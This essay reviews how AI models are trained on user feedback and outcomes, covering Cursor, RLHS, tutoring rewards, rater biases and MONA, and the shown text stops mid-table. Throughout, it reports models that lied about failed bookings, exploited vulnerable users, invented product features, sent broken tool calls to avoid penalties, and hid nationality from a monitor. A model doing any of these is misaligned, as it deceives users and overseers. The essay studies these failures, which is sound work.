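Companies that make coding tools can observe what users do with an answer as well as whether they like it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a model that suggests changes as a programmer types in the code editor Cursor. The programmer either presses Tab to accept a suggestion or carries on typing. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor uses the programmers' responses to train the next version, which reaches users within hours.

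Suppose the company wants the model to make a suggestion only when the programmer is at least 25% likely to accept it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is above zero only when p is above 25%. The model can therefore learn when to stay silent without anyone writing rules for it. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, and also takes account of the size of the suggestion.

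The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If they had accepted 30 out of 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to about 49. This is an improvement for people who find interruptions annoying, though it doesn't show that the accepted code was any better.

How often users accept a suggestion can be a poor measure of how much it helps them. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally built its Copilot assistant to maximise the acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. Programmers might accept a closing bracket 95% of the time, but each one saves only a single keystroke. They might accept a 300-character function only 30% of the time, but that saves an average of 90 keystrokes per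 suggestion. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters remain in the code.

Counting characters could reward needless length. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning produced overlong code with too many comments, so the company added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

The experiment by Mozannar and colleagues suggested that whether code survives is better evidence than whether a programmer accepts it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor applied live training to Composer, a model that makes larger edits and runs commands. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours.

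In a comparison with the previous version, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are small and may not all come from better code, since the new version was also about 10% faster, which could have prevented some complaints. Both measures resemble the reactions that Cursor trains on, so they don't independently show that programmers got more done.

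Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. It reads files and runs commands by sending correctly formatted instructions called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded examples with a broken tool call, so Composer learned to send one on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept the failure from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as failures.

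Feedback from ordinary users may have a similar gap. If a tenant follows a chatbot's advice, loses their flat and never returns to the chatbot, the company's data won't include the eviction. Training on that data could then favour harmful advice if the people it harms tend not to come back.

Composer also increased its reward by asking questions. Suppose an edit earns 1 point if the programmer keeps it and loses 1 if the programmer removes it. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept earns −0.2 on average, while a question earns zero. Asking therefore scores higher than any edit that is more likely to be removed than kept, even if the programmer's instructions were perfectly clear. Composer made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. A good adviser would ask the tenant where they live before discussing the law, but a reward like this gives that question the same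 score as one asked only to avoid the risk of answering.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than simulated tests because users are trying to get something done. The team treats each trick the model finds as a bug report that helps them improve the training. Their claim about users is plausible for faults that appear quickly, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. But the model would still be rewarded for code with a security hole that nobody discovers for a year. Cursor expects its models to take on longer tasks, after which programmers will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because users will know more about the outcome when they give it.

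### When people choose what they don't want

What users approve of, what they do and what benefits them can differ. A tenant may like a brisk letter drafted by an assistant, send it to the landlord and then lose the flat. This would be a success if measured by approval or behaviour. People can also follow advice and be no better off, as in the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues.

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. Recommender systems, which select videos, posts and products, have long relied on it. They typically rank items by how likely a user is to click on them or how long the user is expected to stay. Clicks and viewing time reflect real choices about how to spend time or money, so hypothetical bias isn't the problem.

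*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) questions whether what users do shows what they value. It describes users as having an impulsive self and a long-run self, and treats the long-run self's preferences as the real ones. Someone who wishes the crisps weren't on the table may still eat them. Suppose one video feed gives a user ten enjoyable minutes, after which they stop. Another keeps them watching for 40 minutes, and they wish afterwards that they had stopped after five. A system that measures value by viewing time will rate the second feed four times as valuable. The paper assumes a platform that wants to benefit its users, so the mistake doesn't depend on a profit motive.

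A chatbot company that judged its assistant by how often people returned could also end up favoring flattery. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made people more inclined to come back.

Real choices are still informative. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) reviews work on whether following users' choices helps or harms them. A mathematical model by Anwar and Hardt shows that it can harm them, because a system can exploit the gap between what tempts users and what serves them in the long run. In a large field experiment, by contrast, Donnelly and colleagues estimated that personalised rankings benefited shoppers substantially compared with a uniform list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. But economists usually estimate such benefits from purchases, and a purchase may not reveal whether the shopper later regretted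 it.

A company may be able to learn more about what benefits users without losing their attention. Besbes and Kanoria (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, study a platform that can show several items at once. It can learn about individual tastes while losing few clicks by placing a few risky items that a user might love next to popular ones. In their model, a platform that is patient enough gets close to the best possible result for both engagement and the user's benefit.

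An assistant that gives only one answer has less room to experiment, because trying an unusual answer means withholding the usual one. It could offer the tenant both the letter and the warning, but the tenant's choice would show only which looked better at the time. To learn which was better for the tenant, the company would have to ask again after the landlord responded.

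## Training experiments that compare immediate approval with outcomes

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on the approval of simulated users. The experiment, which predates the GPT-4o episode, isolates the effect of users' clicks. The models are old by now, but the experiment still clearly shows how training on approval that users give too early can affect a model.

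### Models trained on simulated clicks

The researchers began with a version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users. After a round of conversations, the simulated users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training made the approved kind of reply more likely and the disapproved kind less likely, and the next round began with the updated model.

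In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that only the assistant can see. The simulated users responded negatively to hearing about errors, so the assistant soon learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. A real traveller would click thumbs-up long before discovering the lie at the airport.

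In another setting, users were wondering whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. They heard the assistant's advice, decided, and acted before giving their last rating. The researchers arranged for those who went ahead to enjoy it, which improved their later ratings, and the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but it shows that a rating isn't necessarily better for being given after an outcome, because the first cigarette may be pleasant and the illness comes decades later.

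A few easily swayed users can affect what a model learns in training. In a setting that resembled therapy, only 2% of users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful plans. The assistant could identify them from background details about each user, and it learned to encourage them while giving everyone else normal advice. Suppose 20 users in 1,000 like such encouragement and 980 dislike it. An assistant that treats everyone alike gets more approval by withholding encouragement, but one that can tell the two groups apart can please all 1,000. Hired raters are safer in this respect because a model usually knows nothing about them and can exploit only weaknesses that most raters share.

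The remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the assistant then stopped lying but steered more users away from booking. The harmful models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change.

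The researchers had instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows the effects of training on misleading approval, but not how often real people give it.

### Foresight and hindsight

According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), training still relies heavily on ratings of how satisfying a conversation was. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The rater judges the advice only after seeing what probably happened when the user followed it.

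The paper measures what advice is worth by adding up how well things go for the user afterwards:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ).

Here s is the state of the world at each step, a is what the user does, r is how good that is for the user, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Nobody knows U at the end of a conversation, so someone has to estimate it. *Foresight value* is the estimate based on what the user believes at that point. *Hindsight value* is the estimate based on the predictions of a separate model of the world:

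foresight value = average of EU(s, z) when s follows the user's beliefs, b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z) when s follows the separate model's predictions, P(s | w).

In these formulas, z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, w is the information given to the separate model, and EU(s, z) is the expected value of U if the world is in state s and the user acts on z. The assistant's answer affects both values through z, because it influences what the user does. It also affects foresight value by changing what the user believes about the world.

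Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and there is a 30% chance that a cheap set has it. A suitable set is worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. One chatbot claims that the set has 8K. The shopper is now 90% sure and buys it, so the purchase has a foresight value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 but a hindsight value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Another chatbot admits that it doesn't know, and the shopper buys nothing, so both values are 0. The bluff therefore rates higher than the honest answer in foresight but lower in hindsight. A more persuasive bluff could raise the foresight value to almost 1, but the hindsight value would stay at −0.4, because the model that predicts the result isn't given the conversation.

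Liang and colleagues argue that this protects training even if the predictions are somewhat wrong, since the assistant can't distort them. That is true, but the assistant could still learn to exploit errors in them. If the separate model predicted that 60% of such sets had 8K, the bluff would score 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and training would favour it. Training would also favour the brisk letter if a simulator underestimated how often landlords evict tenants.

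The prediction also has to look far enough ahead. If it covers N steps, later events can change the comparison between two answers by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (best r − worst r) / (1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9 and r is between 0 and 1, this limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. In the tenant's case, a simulation that ended after four weeks would miss an eviction in the tenth week.

### A simulated shop

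The main test took place in an imaginary online shop, where a customer with one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, chose among three products. The chatbot had a table of each product's features, some marked as unspecified. The customer couldn't see the table and had to ask the chatbot.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, produces the preference labels by simulating a customer who consults two shops' chatbots and decides after each conversation what to buy, if anything. For hindsight training, the researchers tell the model whether the item it bought meets the requirement before it judges which shop gave better service. For comparison, it also judges the shops without this information. The researchers collected 10,000 training labels for each task and used them to train smaller models, either through a reward model or directly on the pairs.

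The simulated customer has nothing to lose in either case, and no reason to treat one kind of label as more important. The two kinds of training therefore differ in what the customer knows about the outcome, but not in the customer's stake or influence.

The researchers scored each purchase against the product table. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable item scores −1. A suitable item scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scores 0.8. They call the average score true utility. These are the results for Llama-2-7B with simulated customers, whose satisfaction is on a scale from −1 to 1:

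| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings, with a reward model | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight ratings, with a reward model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Immediate ratings, directly on the pairs | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Hindsight ratings, directly on the pairs | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, because every other result scores zero or more. Almost all of them were delighted with the service. The researchers found the same pattern when the chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

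Hindsight training also worked when the small model being trained simulated the results itself, although true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12 in the version with a reward model. This is encouraging, but shopping is easy to simulate because the result of a purchase depends on a fact about the product. The result of withholding rent is harder to simulate because it depends on a landlord, a court and the tenant's savings.

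### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, 100 per version. Participants received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

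| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The difference in immediate ratings could easily be due to chance, so a company that asked people only at the end of the conversation would have thought the chatbots equally good. Participants' immediate ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot correlated with how well they had shopped, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. Training on immediate ratings seems to have made them much less useful for evaluating the chatbot.

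This is the most direct evidence that outcome knowledge can improve training, but it comes from a very favourable case. The chatbot had information that the customer couldn't check, the truth was revealed right after the purchase, and it was clear whether the advice had been good. The purchases were also staged, and participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work and spent none of their own money. The 200 people worked through only ten shopping tasks, with replies generated in advance, so the evidence is narrower than the number of participants suggests.

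The training labels came from a language model, which may not judge as people do. To check this, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of conversations. The majority agreed with the model every time, but that would not be very surprising even if the majority normally agreed with it only 75% of the time. The model's decisions about what to buy matched people's 95% of the time.

The hindsight-trained models had another weakness. A simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot said that the $950 one was the only suitable option. The customer bought it, found that the racks were adjustable, and had no reason to complain. Similarly, the programmers couldn't notice the time that a better assistant had saved them. The researchers also tried showing the customer all the products' features before the rating,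 which would reveal the cheaper dishwasher, but nobody can show the tenant how the other letter would have turned out.

### Follow-up work

Liang and colleagues published *RLHS* at a conference in July 2026, but no other research group seems to have published a replication. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, went back to the shop and the models trained on immediate ratings to find out what had gone wrong. They looked at what the chatbot said about the feature the customer wanted in the cheapest product:

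| What the product table said | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions to estimate how likely it considered each claim. They concluded that training had made it less committed to reporting the truth, more than it had confused it about the products. Giving such a chatbot better information would therefore probably not make it honest. This follow-up explains the damage from immediate ratings but doesn't independently confirm it, because it uses the same models and shop.

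*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to the effects of advice on society. A language model reads the assistant's answer and predicts a chain of events that might follow, such as a change in employment. It then describes how each affected group might respond. The assistant revises its answer using these predictions, and the researchers use the revised answers as preferred examples in training.

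The revised answers usually beat those from other methods on safety tests. On one test with the Vicuna model, they won 77% of comparisons with the best of several ordinary answers. On another, they won only 52% and tied 17%. These tests assess whether an answer looks safe, not whether the predicted events would happen. The simulator is also given the answer it is assessing, which the method in *RLHS* avoids, so an answer that confidently promised good results might lead the simulator to predict them.

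### Training on results

Some researchers train models on results that a computer can check or a test can measure. How useful the signal is depends partly on how soon it arrives:

| Signal | What it measures | When it arrives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Whether code passes tests, or a mathematical answer or proof is correct | Usually within seconds or minutes | Faults that the check doesn't cover, and whether the user asked for the right thing |
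| Simulated student | Whether a model playing the student can answer a question | At the next reply or the end of a lesson | Whether real students learn and remember |
| Real exam | What students can do without help | After months | Which of the tutor's many choices helped |
| Resolved event | How close a stated probability was to what happened | After days or months, or at once for past events | Whether the forecast helped anyone |

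Code and mathematics are the easiest cases. *Future-as-Label* (2026) notes that training on automatic checks has proved effective there. Confidence, flattery and a warm tone don't affect the result of a check. But a program can pass every test and still be slow, insecure or hard for anyone else to change, and a proof can pass a proof checker even if its theorem isn't the one the user needed. Models may also learn to pass the tests without doing the task, and *SimHack* (2026) presents a method for predicting when this will become common.

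Tutoring is closer to giving advice, because an answer that satisfies the student may not be the one that teaches them most. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) scored each possible reply from a mathematics tutor. Half the score was the chance that the student's next answer would be correct, as predicted by a model of students, and the other half was GPT-4o's rating of the teaching. Replies from the tutor trained on these scores had a 65% predicted chance of leading to a correct answer, compared with 43% for the original model and 45% for human tutors.

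The 65% was produced by the same model of students that supplied the training signal, so part of the improvement may come from exploiting that model's mistakes. Given two turns, only one of which led to a correct answer, the model identified that one about 76% of the time. No real students took part, and even the students in the original conversations were simulated. A correct next answer is also weak evidence of learning, since a tutor can get one by asking an easier question.

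*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) rewards the tutor for the student's success after the conversation. A tutor could earn that reward by giving away the solution, so the researchers also had to reward good teaching.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried to design a test that would not reward this. After the lesson, the simulated student tackles a similar problem with different numbers or a different story. The tutor's messages are hidden, so the student has only its own side of the conversation to work from. The reward is based on the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

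learning gain = (success rate after − success rate before) / (1 − success rate before).

A student who goes from 40% to 55% has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 0.25.

Even this test did not stop the tutor from giving away solutions. Macina and colleagues also used a language model as a judge, which penalised the tutor for stating falsehoods or giving away the solution. With these penalties, the tutor gave away the solution in 31% of conversations and the learning gain was 0.25. Without them, it did so in 61%, and the gain was 0.23. Giving away solutions no longer improved the tutor's score, but it barely lowered it either, so training on the test alone did little to discourage it.

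A separate scoring model scored the tutor's replies above those of human teachers 78% of the time with the penalties and 65% without them. Judging the teaching directly therefore showed a difference that the student's results had not, though each version was trained only once.

The trained tutor also stopped asking students to work independently. The benefits of independent work appear over several problems, but the tutor received its reward after just one. The simulated student can't become dependent on its tutor over a school year, so the researchers couldn't measure how much this change would harm a real student.

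A more realistic simulator may help. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a chess tutor that gives advice on mistakes taken from real students' records. A model trained to imitate students predicts the move a student would try next, and a chess program scores that move. Training with this simulator produced a better tutor than training with GPT-5.4 playing the student. The result is only a proof of concept, but it suggests that a simulator needs to predict how people behave as well as solve the problem.

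Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment with students in ten high schools in Taipei, who all took a five-month programming course with the same AI tutor. Half received practice problems in a fixed order, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the rest. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with algorithm-chosen problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final written exam taken without AI. That is enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

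The exam came too late to guide the choice of problems during the course, so the algorithm used quicker signals, including how many serious attempts a student needed and what the student asked the chatbot. The exam results later showed that choosing problems this way had worked. A company could do something similar with housing advice by training on early signs of success and following a smaller group of tenants long enough to check whether those signs were reliable. But Chung and colleagues didn't train the chatbot itself, so their trial doesn't show that training a model on exam results can improve its answers.

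Forecasting models can be trained on past events, which avoids the wait for outcomes. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket whose answers were already known. The model searched the web for evidence, with filters to block anything published after each question's cutoff date, and then gave a probability. Its reward was based on the Brier score, the quadratic scoring rule expressed as a penalty.

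On 265 test questions, the trained model averaged 0.254, where lower is better, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap is too small to show that the trained model forecasts better, but that model cost about 5% as much to run. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses events that haven't happened yet. The model makes its predictions, the system fills in the rewards when the results arrive, and training continues on a daily cycle. The model can't find the answers online because they don't exist yet, but a question about an event a year away takes a year to score.

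A forecasting model might supply the reliable simulator that hindsight training needs, even if it could only predict an eviction and not suggest how to prevent it. A developer could train one on housing court records and have it estimate the chance of eviction for a tenant who has stopped paying rent, without showing it the assistant's argument for withholding the rent. But the records would cover only tenants who had chosen to withhold rent. If those with the strongest cases were the most likely to do so, the model would make withholding rent look safer than it is for other tenants.

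## How knowing or rewarding outcomes can distort judgment

The shoppers who rated a chatbot after learning whether their purchase met the requirement could judge it easily, because an unsuitable product probably meant the chatbot had misled them. Advice about housing, health or money is harder to judge by its result. A tenant can follow sensible advice and still lose the flat, or get the heating repaired despite following reckless advice. Raters who know what happened have to allow for luck, which people are bad at doing.

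### Good decisions that end badly

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that stopped him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings also showed the bias.

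Another of the experiments suggests that a developer who tries to be fair by showing raters what would have happened with both answers could add a second bias. Students rated a man's choice between $200 and an 80% chance of $300 on a scale from −30 to 30. They rated gambling at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

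In the last experiment, students in a course on decision-making imagined that a classmate would choose between decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. An ordinary deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in a mystery deck. In two versions of the story, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching was sensible after a black card, which suggested that the mystery deck had fewer reds, but a mistake after a red one. The classmate who made the mistake happened to win twice, and 13 students became more willing to let this person choose for them, while one became less willing. The classmate who switched sensibly lost twice, and 3 students became more willing, while 12 became less willing.

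Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. On average, participants rated the decision 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when the patient died. Most thought the outcome ought to count, but the bias also appeared among the 44 who didn't (1.71 against 0.96). Nobody rated the decision without knowing the result, so we can't tell whether success raised the ratings or death lowered them. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, lists no other attempt to repeat the original study. A shift of 1.1 points would reverse a preference label whenever the answer with the luckier outcome was worse by less than 1.1 points.

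Raters shouldn't ignore outcomes altogether, though. Wittlin (2016) argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that courts have been too wary of outcome evidence, because a bad outcome can be a sign of a bad decision. Suppose sound advice ends in eviction 10% of the time and reckless advice 30% of the time, and a rater who can't tell them apart starts at even odds. An eviction should raise the rater's estimate of the chance that the advice was reckless to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. If the tenant stays, the estimate should fall only to 44%. A housing lawyer who can already see that the advice is sound should hardly change her mind in either case.

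Baron and Hershey also accept that outcomes can help people judge decisions. In their experiments, participants knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, so the outcome gave them no further information about the quality of the decision. They consider outcomes especially useful when decision-makers have a reason to deceive their evaluators. This fits the simulated shop, where the chatbot had information about which features were missing and claimed them anyway.

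### What a flood proves

Knowing the outcome can also change how likely people think it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this on 76 Stanford students with a 30-minute recording about a new drawbridge. Ice or loose boats could get stuck under the bridge in winter and flood the land upstream. Hiring an operator would prevent this for $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1 million, so hiring one was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

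Some students heard the evidence at a planning hearing, and 24% of them voted to hire the operator. Others heard it at a trial, after the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to consider only what the city could have known, yet 57.7% found the city liable. In a third group, the judge also warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone, but 56% still found the city liable.

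Some of the increase could be reasonable. Suppose a careful juror thinks there is an 80% chance that the yearly risk is 5% and a 20% chance that it is 20%. The average is 8%, too low to justify an operator. After a flood in the first winter, the two possibilities become equally likely and the average rises to 12.5%. Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that it is not a fallacy to become more confident that the evidence pointed to a flood after learning that one happened. The students at the trial may also have wanted to blame someone, which those at the hearing had no reason to do.

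A court should use the 8% because it must judge whether the city acted reasonably on what it knew at the time, while a developer should use the 12.5% because it wants the assistant to give better advice next time. Hindsight is therefore less of a problem for training than for negligence law, as long as raters don't treat one eviction as proof that eviction was always likely.

Professional training doesn't reliably prevent hindsight bias. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich found it in a study of 167 federal magistrate judges (*Inside the Judicial Mind*, 2001). Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan had 84 German judges read about a criminal case with or without its outcome. Those who knew the outcome thought the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence (summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*).

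Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011), in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, got a different result. They asked 900 American judges whether the police had good enough grounds for a search. Judges who knew what the search had turned up estimated its chances of success differently from those who didn't, but the two groups ruled similarly. In a later review, *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (2017), Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that the judges were relying on earlier cases instead of estimating probabilities. If that is right, specific criteria could also help protect raters from hindsight. For example, raters could judge whether an answer mentions the risk of eviction instead of whether it was good advice.

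Telling raters to try harder probably won't help. According to Kamin and Rachlinski, earlier researchers had tried warnings, appeals for more effort and rewards for unbiased answers, and none worked. Oeberst and Goeckenjan explain that the bias comes from effortful thinking, as people look for the causes of what happened and overlook whatever suggested a different outcome. Making people write down reasons why things could have turned out differently has worked better, but the students at the trial didn't have to do this.

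### Answering for results or for reasons

A company could hold raters responsible for results by paying them when tenants who follow the answer they chose keep their flats, or it could make them explain each choice to a housing lawyer. In a 1999 research review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that having to justify a judgment makes people think more carefully only under certain conditions. People need to know in advance that they will have to explain themselves, and the audience should care about accuracy and about how they reached the judgment. It also helps if they don't know the audience's opinion, because people tend to lean towards it when they do. Elected judges may likewise lean towards voters' opinions. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a study in which Pennsylvania judges imposed harsher sentences around the time voters decided whether to keep them.

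Later work is more favorable to accountability for results. In 2017, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues reported on a ten-month forecasting tournament in which they had randomly assigned more than a thousand people to be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. Forecasters held accountable for accuracy did better than those held accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those held accountable for reasoning shared more useful knowledge, and those held accountable for both kept some of each advantage.

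Good and bad luck partly cancel out for a forecaster who sees many questions resolved in a long tournament, but not for a rater who hears what happened to only one tenant.

### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose Answer A leads to a good result 50% of the time and Answer B 55% of the time. To compare them fairly, a company could give each answer to a separate group of tenants. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

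cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Here the bracket is 0.25 + 0.2475 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so each group needs about 1,560 tenants. The number rises quickly as the difference shrinks:

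| Difference to detect | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| Success rises from 50% to 70% | 90 |
| Success rises from 50% to 60% | 385 |
| Success rises from 50% to 55% | 1,560 |
| Success rises from 50% to 51% | 39,200 |
| Evictions rise from 1% to 2% | 2,310 |

Supporters of hindsight feedback can reply that training doesn't have to settle each comparison separately. If one tenant follows A, another follows B, and only one of them succeeds, the tenant who followed B will be the successful one 55% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.2 between the two Bradley–Terry scores. The signal is weak but correctly favors B, and a reward model can combine it with thousands of similar cases. A company like Cursor has plenty of cases, but an assistant may get far fewer questions about rent and broken heating under one city's law, and averaging them with other housing questions could hide the rule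 that matters.

Averaging also doesn't help when some outcomes are less likely to be reported than others. Suppose 1,000 tenants follow each answer. With A, 500 get their heating back, 300 stay cold and 200 lose their flats. With B, 550 get their heating back and 450 stay cold. The company later messages everyone, and 40% of those still at home reply, but only 10% of those evicted do. Among the replies, A has succeeded 59% of the time and B 55%, even though more tenants got their heating back with B. Messaging ten times as many tenants would only make the company more confident in the wrong ranking.

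Preference labels also don't record how severe an outcome is. Suppose withholding rent gets repairs done sooner for 90 tenants in 100, which is worth $200 to each, while the other 10 are evicted and lose $5,000 each. On average, a tenant loses $320. But a rater who sees each result would prefer Answer A in 90 of 100 comparisons, and the reward model would score it 2.2 higher. Rewarding the assistant according to the amount gained or lost would fix this, but the average would then depend mostly on a few large losses, and the company would need even more cases to estimate it.

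Results also arrive late. By the time a tenant is evicted, the company may already have replaced the model that advised them. Some harms fall on people whom the company never asks. Advice to take credit for a colleague's work may get the user promoted, and a follow-up survey that asks only users would count it as a success.

Learning from harmful outcomes also requires letting the harm happen. In the last row of the table, about 46 tenants in one group would be evicted and 23 in the other, so the company would learn that an answer was dangerous only after about 23 extra evictions. Medical researchers ask patients for consent and stop a trial early if one treatment is clearly doing harm. A company that already suspects an answer is dangerous has no good reason to keep giving it to people just to collect evidence.

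### When the model learns to produce the measured result

Even perfect records can mislead training if the assistant learns to influence them. If a company rewarded its assistant for keeping tenants out of eviction court, the assistant might learn to persuade them to move out before the landlord files a case. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. The broken tool calls made by Cursor's Composer were an example from live use.

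A rater who read the advice to move out could reject it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, are more concerned about plans that take several steps, each of which looks harmless. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It changes what the model is trying to increase at each step:

ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

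MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's approval of it

The overseer is whoever or whatever supplies the reward, so a rater could be the overseer. The overseer judges how useful each step is likely to be, without seeing what follows it. The model can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step helps.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests and trivial ones both earn 0.9 for being correct. The program then earns 0.5 for passing half of the thorough tests, or 1 for passing all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training rewards the choice of tests with the total, which is 1.4 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA rewards that choice with only the tests' own score, which is 0.9 either way, so the model has no incentive to make them trivial.

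Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output. Its programs scored well on those tests but badly on a separate, thorough set. With MONA, the model's measured reward was lower but its programs were better. The set-up was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

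In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then approved or rejected the loan based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the researchers' invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, which the monitor did not detect. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it emphasised how little money she had left over. With MONA, the model performed about as well as it could without using nationality.

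The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinarily trained model still left nationality out. The model probably had this habit before training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide anything.

The researchers then based approval on outcomes rather than on whether an overseer thought a summary looked good. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and rewarded the summary according to the resulting decision. The model went back to hiding nationality in its tone, even though it was still optimising one step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues cite this as a concrete way Liang and colleagues' hindsight method could fail.

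They rank several ways of approving a step, from the safest to the least safe:

| What the approval depends on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Whether the overseer could use the step to finish the task | The model can learn only plans that the overseer could carry out |
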